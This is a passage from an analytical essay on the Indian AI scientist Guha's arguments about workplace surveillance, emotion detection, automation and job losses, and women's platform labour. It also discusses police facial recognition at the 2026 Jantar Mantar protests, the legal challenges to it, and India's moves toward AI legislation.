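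Short contracts put similar pressure on warehouse workers. Nataraj, Taylor and Briken (2025), in *Technology and the Labour Process*, drew on interviews with 74 warehouse and logistics workers around Bangalore, mostly at Amazon and Flipkart and their affiliates, and on six weeks that one of the researchers spent as an Amazon picker. Handheld scanners tracked each item and the person handling it, and supervisors also watched the workers. Agencies and other third parties employed 59 of the 74. Most workers were on one-month contracts, which the employer extended or ended according to performance. A worker who had a slow week could therefore lose their job within a month, even if no manager had threatened them. All the interviewees were men, because the researcher could not get access to women.

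Secrecy makes the anxiety worse. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024) describes a worker who learned only from colleagues that he had to stay above 85 per cent productivity or risk being removed from a project. He still didn't know how the employer calculated the figure.

### Emotion detection

Guha was bluntest about the last stage of monitoring, in which some companies claim that their software can tell which employees are irritable or likely to harass a colleague. He called this pseudoscience and "fraud". In the 2021 paper on gender, Mohla and colleagues compared emotion detection to pathognomy, the old practice of reading feelings from faces. They cited a review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four others, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019).

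Barrett's group found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But people also express anger in many other ways, and scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Expressions vary between cultures and situations. A face therefore carries some information about emotion, but far too little for a camera to establish what a particular employee feels. "Fraud" is a stronger charge, since it implies that the sellers know their product doesn't work. The review covered only faces, so it doesn't settle what software can infer from a voice or a heartbeat.

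Predicting harassment would be a bad idea even with a much better tool. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 people, ten of whom will harass someone, software that is right 80 per cent of the time about both harassers and non-harassers would flag eight of the ten and 198 people who will not harass anyone. Only about 4 per cent of the people flagged would be future harassers.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited the sale and use of systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In the preamble, EU legislators cited the technology's weak scientific basis and the imbalance of power between employers and staff, which are also Guha's two objections. The ban doesn't cover software that guesses a person's mood from the wording of an email, and detecting a driver's tiredness remains legal because the Act doesn't treat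 tiredness as an emotion. India has no equivalent ban. In *Regulation and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in India*, Jauch found no regulation there that deals directly or exclusively with AI.

### Automation and Indian jobs

Monitoring and job loss are connected, because a detailed record of how someone does a task may help a company automate it. *Future of Labour Post COVID-19*, a Cyber Democracy podcast series based on a Suno India webinar of 30 May 2020, asked whether employers would use workers' data to replace them with machines. Guha was the guest on the last of its three episodes, after Aditi Surie and Urvashi Aneja.

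Guha's position is clearer in the 2021 paper, in which Mohla and colleagues predicted that AI would lower the wages of workers in the middle of the pay scale and eliminate whole categories of jobs in some sectors. They argued that there would be fewer low-level and mid-level jobs even if AI mostly assisted people. If software lets eight clerks do the work of ten, a firm with the same amount of work needs two fewer clerks, but cheaper services can attract more customers and so create more work. Guha's labour-mapping project, which ended in 2024, is not known to have produced an estimate of jobs lost or gained.

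Recent evidence from Indian IT, the sector most exposed to current AI, is mixed. The trade body NASSCOM estimated that the industry added about 126,000 jobs in the year to March 2025 and employed 5.8 million people. In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services, the largest firm, announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2 per cent of its staff. Its workforce shrank by nearly 20,000 between July and September. The chief executive, K. Krithivasan, blamed a skills mismatch and denied that gains from AI were the cause.

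Companies have their own reasons for blaming or not blaming AI for layoffs, so neither their statements nor the layoffs themselves establish much about whether AI caused them. In 2015, years before generative AI could write software, TCS was already laying off people in its lowest performance band, as Chakramakkil Sathian recounts. Some of them had high ratings that the company had marked down to fit the curve.

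Commentators mostly expect further job losses. The expert interviewed in Rediff's *Job Losses Will Come First, Job Creation Will Come Later* (2025) thought many Indians in repetitive white-collar jobs in IT, law, finance and the media could become redundant. In Newslaundry's *AI's 'magical' future* (2026), Vivek Kaul warned that job losses would spread because one person's spending is another's income. Kaul added that people usually overestimate a new technology's short-term effects and underestimate its long-term ones. These are forecasts, and IT employs only about 1 per cent of Indian workers. Guha's prediction of mass displacement is plausible, and AI's current abilities make it more plausible than it was in 2021, but Indian employment figures have not yet confirmed it.

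### Women and hidden labour

The 2021 paper is also Guha's main account of the work that goes into AI. Mohla and colleagues began with microwork, small online tasks such as labelling data that people in scattered locations do for piece-rate pay. Some microworkers produce and clean the data that AI systems learn from, and others check the systems' output. Doing this work in-house would cost AI companies too much, so they rely on platforms. Platform companies such as Uber and Amazon in turn use machine learning to manage their workers. The AI industry therefore depends on platform work and also helps it grow.

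The authors called the result a distributed digital Taylorism. The platform divides work into tiny tasks and can replace anyone who does them badly, so workers have little bargaining power over pay. Mohla and colleagues argued that women lose most. Platforms offer no maternity leave or health benefits, and women already have less representation in unions. Unpaid housework also leaves them less time to retrain, which is another problem for the National Strategy's reskilling plan.

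The mechanism is believable, but the figures support it only weakly. The paper cites a 2017 International Labour Organization survey in which a third of online crowd workers were women, and 15 per cent of the women mentioned domestic care as a factor, compared with 5 per cent of the men. If care was why these women chose to work from home, platforms brought them into paid work rather than pushing them out. Showing that platforms push women out would require following women as their jobs moved onto platforms.

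They also cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that automation threatened 11 per cent of women's jobs, a higher share than for men. The estimate was based on 30 mostly rich countries, not including India. They wrote that women's share of American computing degrees had fallen to 37.1 per cent by 1984, but that figure was the peak after a long rise. The reworked 2024 version, *Thinking beyond Bias*, repeats the survey, the estimate and the mistake, although generative AI had arrived in the meantime.

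### The new labour codes

In the Internet Freedom Foundation talk, the host asked how surveillance affected workers' rights. Guha said labour law could "not really" be used to protect them, because governments had recently weakened it. He said only politics, through regulation and law, could defeat the market logic that brought these systems into workplaces.

Guha probably had in mind the four labour codes that Parliament passed in 2019 and 2020. They came into force on 21 November 2025 and replaced 29 central laws. In a change that clearly favours employers, factories, mines and plantations now need government permission for redundancies only if they have at least 300 workers, up from 100. The permission rule never protected programmers at a firm like Merchador, so the change makes no difference to them.

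Other changes help workers. Every worker should now get a letter of appointment, and the codes recognise gig and platform workers in national law for the first time. Platforms must pay 1 to 2 per cent of their turnover into a social security fund for these workers. A delivery rider can expect some welfare benefits, but the codes don't make the rider an employee with a right to the minimum wage.

None of the codes limits monitoring software. The closest provision requires employers to give 21 days' notice before introducing new rules of discipline, or new techniques likely to lead to redundancies. A union could argue that a score which decides who has to leave is a rule of discipline. Even if a court agreed, workers would get notice but could not block the change. The older law contained much the same rule.

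Karnataka, the state that includes Bangalore, went further in 2025 with its own law for platform workers. Workers can ask a platform how its automated systems affect their pay, ratings and access to work, and the platform must give them a written reason and 14 days' notice before it dismisses them. This is the kind of binding law Guha wants, but it doesn't cover warehouse pickers on agency contracts or IT staff whose employers score them.

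## Facial recognition, generative AI and the case for law

When someone asked at the end of the talk on workplace surveillance whether all AI was bad, Guha said that it depends on the use, and that Guha would not have become an AI scientist otherwise. Guha ruled out using AI for policing, judging and making policy. According to The Leaflet, Guha's reason was "You should not have arbitrary processes in those things."

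Guha gave no examples for courts or policy, but presumably objects to software that makes decisions, or comes close to making them, rather than to all government use of AI. Guha's own work on burn scars in the Amazon produced the sort of evidence a forest ministry would want. Facial recognition, software that matches an image of a face to a stored identity, is a hard case because police can act on a match within seconds.

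### From a score to a suspect

A facial recognition program converts a face into a list of numbers, and two photographs of the same person should produce similar lists. The program compares two lists, calculates a similarity score, and reports a match if the score is above a threshold that someone has to choose. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, between the face at the screen and the owner's. Police usually search for one face among many, which the Carnegie Endowment in 2020 called identification, as distinct from verification. Each extra record in the database adds another chance of a false match.

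Suppose police scan 20,000 people at a rally against a watchlist of 10,000, and the program wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. Because the program compares each face with 10,000 others, about one in every 100 people who are not on the list will match somebody who is, which makes about 200 false alerts. If 50 people on the list are in the crowd and the program finds 45 of them, officers get about 245 alerts, of which 18 per cent are right. A stricter threshold might cut false matches to one in ten million comparisons but also lose five of the 45 correct ones. Officers would then get about 60 alerts, and two-thirds would be right.

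Delhi Police told the Internet Freedom Foundation in 2022 that it treated a similarity of 80 per cent or more as a positive match. An 80 per cent similarity score does not mean an 80 per cent chance of having the right person. In the example, that chance was 18 or 67 per cent depending on the threshold, and it would have been lower if fewer wanted people had turned up.

Whether this is "arbitrary" depends on what Guha meant. The program gives the same two photographs the same score every time, whereas an officer's memory for faces is less consistent. Errors are also becoming rarer. In 2018 Delhi Police told the Delhi High Court that its system for tracing missing children was 2 per cent accurate, and the best programs now do far better with clear photographs. If Guha objected only to mistakes, the objection would weaken as the software improved.

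The objection is stronger if "arbitrary" means that no rule binds the people using the software. Officers choose the threshold, who goes on the list and what happens after a match. Since 1974, India's Supreme Court has similarly treated arbitrary state action as a breach of the constitutional right to equality. Better software doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, since a perfect system could identify everyone at a demonstration. Even so, a complete ban on police use seems too broad. When police are looking for a lost child, an officer can check a match before acting on it, and a mistake may lead to nothing worse than an unnecessary phone call.

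### The missing statute

In the same talk, Guha said that India "does not have a law against facial recognition" and described an "absolute policy vacuum". Guha was discussing workplaces, and India's data protection law was then still a bill, which Guha thought weaker than the draft by Justice B. N. Srikrishna's committee. Sinha (2024) found in *The Landscape of Facial Recognition Technologies in India* that by March 2024 the technology had spread from police forces to hospitals, schools and the food and drink industry.

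Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023. It requires an organisation to have a person's consent, or another ground listed in the Act, to process their digital data, including images of their face. The Act restrains the police much less, because most of its duties and rights don't apply to data processed to prevent, detect or investigate an offence. The central government can also exempt a state agency altogether, for reasons that include public order. Even the ordinary duties were not yet in force in July 2026, because the rules of November 2025 gave organisations 18 months to prepare.

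Police more often rely on the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act of 2022, which lets them take photographs, fingerprints and iris scans from convicts and people they arrest but doesn't mention scanning crowds. LiveLaw's August 2026 analysis, *When State Watches Protest*, found no Indian statute that authorises, regulates or limits police facial recognition at public assemblies. Guha's statement is therefore still correct for the police, but it is now out of date for private employers, who will have duties under the 2023 Act.

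Protesters can rely on the constitution. In *Puttaswamy* (2017), the Supreme Court recognised a fundamental right to privacy that extends to public places. The state may interfere with it only under a law, for a legitimate aim and in proportion to that aim. The Bombay High Court held in 2019 that the state can't satisfy this test merely by invoking law and order.

### The protests of July 2026

The most important test so far began at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's usual protest site, where in July 2026 a movement called the Cockroach Janta Party led a sit-in over the leak of the medical college entrance exam. On 20 July protesters marched towards Parliament. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *The Surveillance State Comes to India's Gen Z Protests* (2026) describes police photographers, AI-enabled cameras, surveillance vans and smart glasses. In a journalist's video of 23 July, a screen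 inside a van seemed to show protesters' faces beside their names, a stored photograph and the probability of a match. The video was too short for the centre to identify the database the names came from.

Aishe Ghosh, a former student union president, took the police to the Delhi High Court over their constant filming and a permanent surveillance tower at the site. Ghosh also alleged that officers had threatened to send protesters' photographs to their parents and colleges, according to Bar and Bench's *PIL filed before Delhi High Court against police surveillance of CJP protest*. At the hearing on 24 July, which ANI covered in *Delhi HC Hears Arguments on Protest Surveillance, Right to Privacy* (2026), Ghosh's counsel relied on *Puttaswamy*. The central government replied that police lawfully film all protests to keep order.

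Three days later the government said the case no longer served any purpose. ThePrint reported in *PIL over surveillance at Jantar Mantar protest infructuous, Centre tells Delhi HC* that the judges advised Ghosh to "let things cool down further" and to raise the issue in a more general petition. *Jantar Mantar Protests* (Prasad, 2026) reports that on 28 July the court suggested a fresh petition after a study of police procedures and the data protection act. Given the exemptions in that act, the constitution is likely to be more useful for such a petition.

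A. A. Rahim, a member of Parliament for the Communist Party of India (Marxist), took a second challenge to the Supreme Court. He wants the court to declare indiscriminate biometric surveillance of peaceful assemblies unconstitutional and to stop it until Parliament passes a law on it. According to the petition, Delhi Police had admitted that it never assessed the system's effect on privacy, and had earlier said the technology was for tracing missing people and identifying the dead. Rahim's counsel, Menaka Guruswamy, said private companies were storing the data, as The Pioneer reported in *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026). Rahim has asked for disclosure of the contracts with suppliers. Guha's question about who controls AI therefore applies even when the state is the user.

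Delhi Police answered on 18 August, in an affidavit that Roy described in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. The police said they had used the system to keep order, prevent crime and protect life and property. They said it looked only for people they had already booked for serious offences, and did not build or keep profiles of anyone else. They reported that between 20 and 26 July it identified 2,873 people with criminal records, 92 of them linked to more than ten cases each. If the account is accurate, this is narrower than ordinary filming, which records everybody, and it could help officers find a violent offender in a crowd too large to search by eye.

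But the program has to measure a face to check whether it is on the list. The police assurance is about what they keep, and the search still includes every protester in view of the cameras. "Criminal record" is also a loose term here, because it covers people whom police have accused but no court has convicted. People with a case against them may also attend a peaceful protest. The 92 people with more than ten cases made up about 3 per cent of the matches. Roy's report gives no figures for false matches, arrests or crimes prevented, so the total shows how often the system raised an alert but reveals little about whether it made anyone safer.

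The Center for the Study of Organized Hate thinks the lists themselves are probably skewed, because Indian police have long been quicker to record Dalits, Adivasis, Muslims and tribes once labelled "criminal" as suspects. More accurate matching would reproduce that pattern more closely.

The European Union bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, police normally need prior approval from a court or independent authority. Bar and Bench's *Surveillance without statute* describes software from Herta Security, a Spanish company, that reportedly runs on several thousand cameras in India, sometimes in ways that European legal scholars consider illegal in the EU. This is good evidence for Guha's emphasis on law, since the same company's product faces limits in Spain that don't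 exist in India. The EU rules also suggest a middle course between the ban Guha supports and India's lack of legal limits.

### Guha on generative AI

Guha's best-known comments on generative AI, systems that produce text, images, code or other content on request, come from a podcast by the news site The Quint, probably from mid-2023. Guha appeared with Shamim Mokles, a graphic designer who had been experimenting with the new tools. The site published the episode as *Should We Be Worried About ChatGPT and DALL-E?* and, on podcast platforms, as *We Are Worried About The Wrong AI*. The second title better matches the programme's summary, which concludes that less popular uses of AI are "the real threat". The summary also dismisses fears of Frankenstein's monster and of Chitti, a robot that turns on people in a Tamil film.

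The summary doesn't name the less popular uses, but Guha's other talks suggest they include facial recognition and the monitoring of workers. Guha described the podcast as an attempt to demystify the technology, policy and politics of AI for a lay audience, in Hindi and English. An undated episode of a Bangla podcast, *The Coffee House Experience*, covered the policy and politics of AI and its impact on labour. These descriptions show Guha's subjects and priorities but include no detailed claim about what ChatGPT or DALL-E could do.

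The podcast's ranking of dangers is out of date. In 2023 ChatGPT mostly answered questions and DALL-E drew pictures, so it was reasonable to worry more about police cameras. Generative models now carry out long programming tasks with little supervision, and convincing fake video has become common enough for India to legislate against it. Since February 2026 platforms have had three hours to remove illegal AI-generated content after a court or competent authority flags it. Popular AI is now a serious threat too, though police cameras are no less dangerous than before.

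Guha's argument about power holds up better because it doesn't depend on the models being weak. To use an example that is not Guha's, suppose an illustrator charges 10,000 rupees for a book cover and a publisher can get a usable one from an image generator for 500. The publisher saves 9,500 rupees, the generator's owner earns 500 and the illustrator gets nothing, even if the model learned from the illustrator's earlier covers. Readers also gain if the publisher cuts the price of the book. A poor generator would have left the illustrator with some of the work. Better models therefore make it more important to decide who shares in the gains, a question Guha had been raising since before ChatGPT existed.

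### Whether to legislate

Guha proposed using regulation and law against "market logic", as with AI in the workplace, and expected public awareness and education to create the political will for this.

The government took a different view in the India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the IIT Madras centre where Guha has a fellowship, recommended relying on existing laws and voluntary measures for now, and adopted "innovation over restraint" as one of its principles. Hindustan Times' *A light touch for AI Regulation in India* (2025) welcomed the attempt to balance growth and inclusion against deeper inequality. For Guha, voluntary measures would have the same weakness as ethics principles.

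Anurag Mehra, also of IIT Bombay, had already argued in *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that a comprehensive law would soon be out of date. Within two months that year, the government had moved from no regulation to a "risk-based, no-harm" approach. Europe's experience partly supports Mehra. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021 without rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared.

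However, this is an argument against laws that describe a technology in detail. A rule that police need a judge's permission before scanning a protest would have made as much sense in 2023 as it does now, whatever software the police used. Mehra objected to a comprehensive law, so someone could accept that objection and still support a short statute on facial recognition. Waiting left the protesters in July 2026 with no such statute to rely on.

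Guha's remedy has a different problem when the police use facial recognition, because what a law contains then matters more than whether India has one. Market logic doesn't explain the vans at Jantar Mantar. A government that wants to watch protests can write a law that permits it, or exempt its own agencies, as it did in the data protection act. Such a law would meet the first part of the *Puttaswamy* test and leave the courts to decide whether the surveillance was proportionate.

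The government has since moved towards legislation. In July 2026 S. Krishnan, the senior official at the IT ministry, said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", as The Pioneer reported in *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). A month later Jain and Tiwari (2026), in *India's AI Reckoning*, called for a comprehensive law centred on protecting workers, which is close to Guha's position. On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month, focused on AI safety and deepfakes rather than workers, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Later that month Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now justified a law, a reversal that EconoTimes noted in *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

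The consultation paper was still not out on 6 December. Hindustan Times reported in *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) that the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason. The delay came at a time of worldwide concern about AI and encryption. This is Mehra's problem again, since the technology changed before the government had asked the public what a law should contain.
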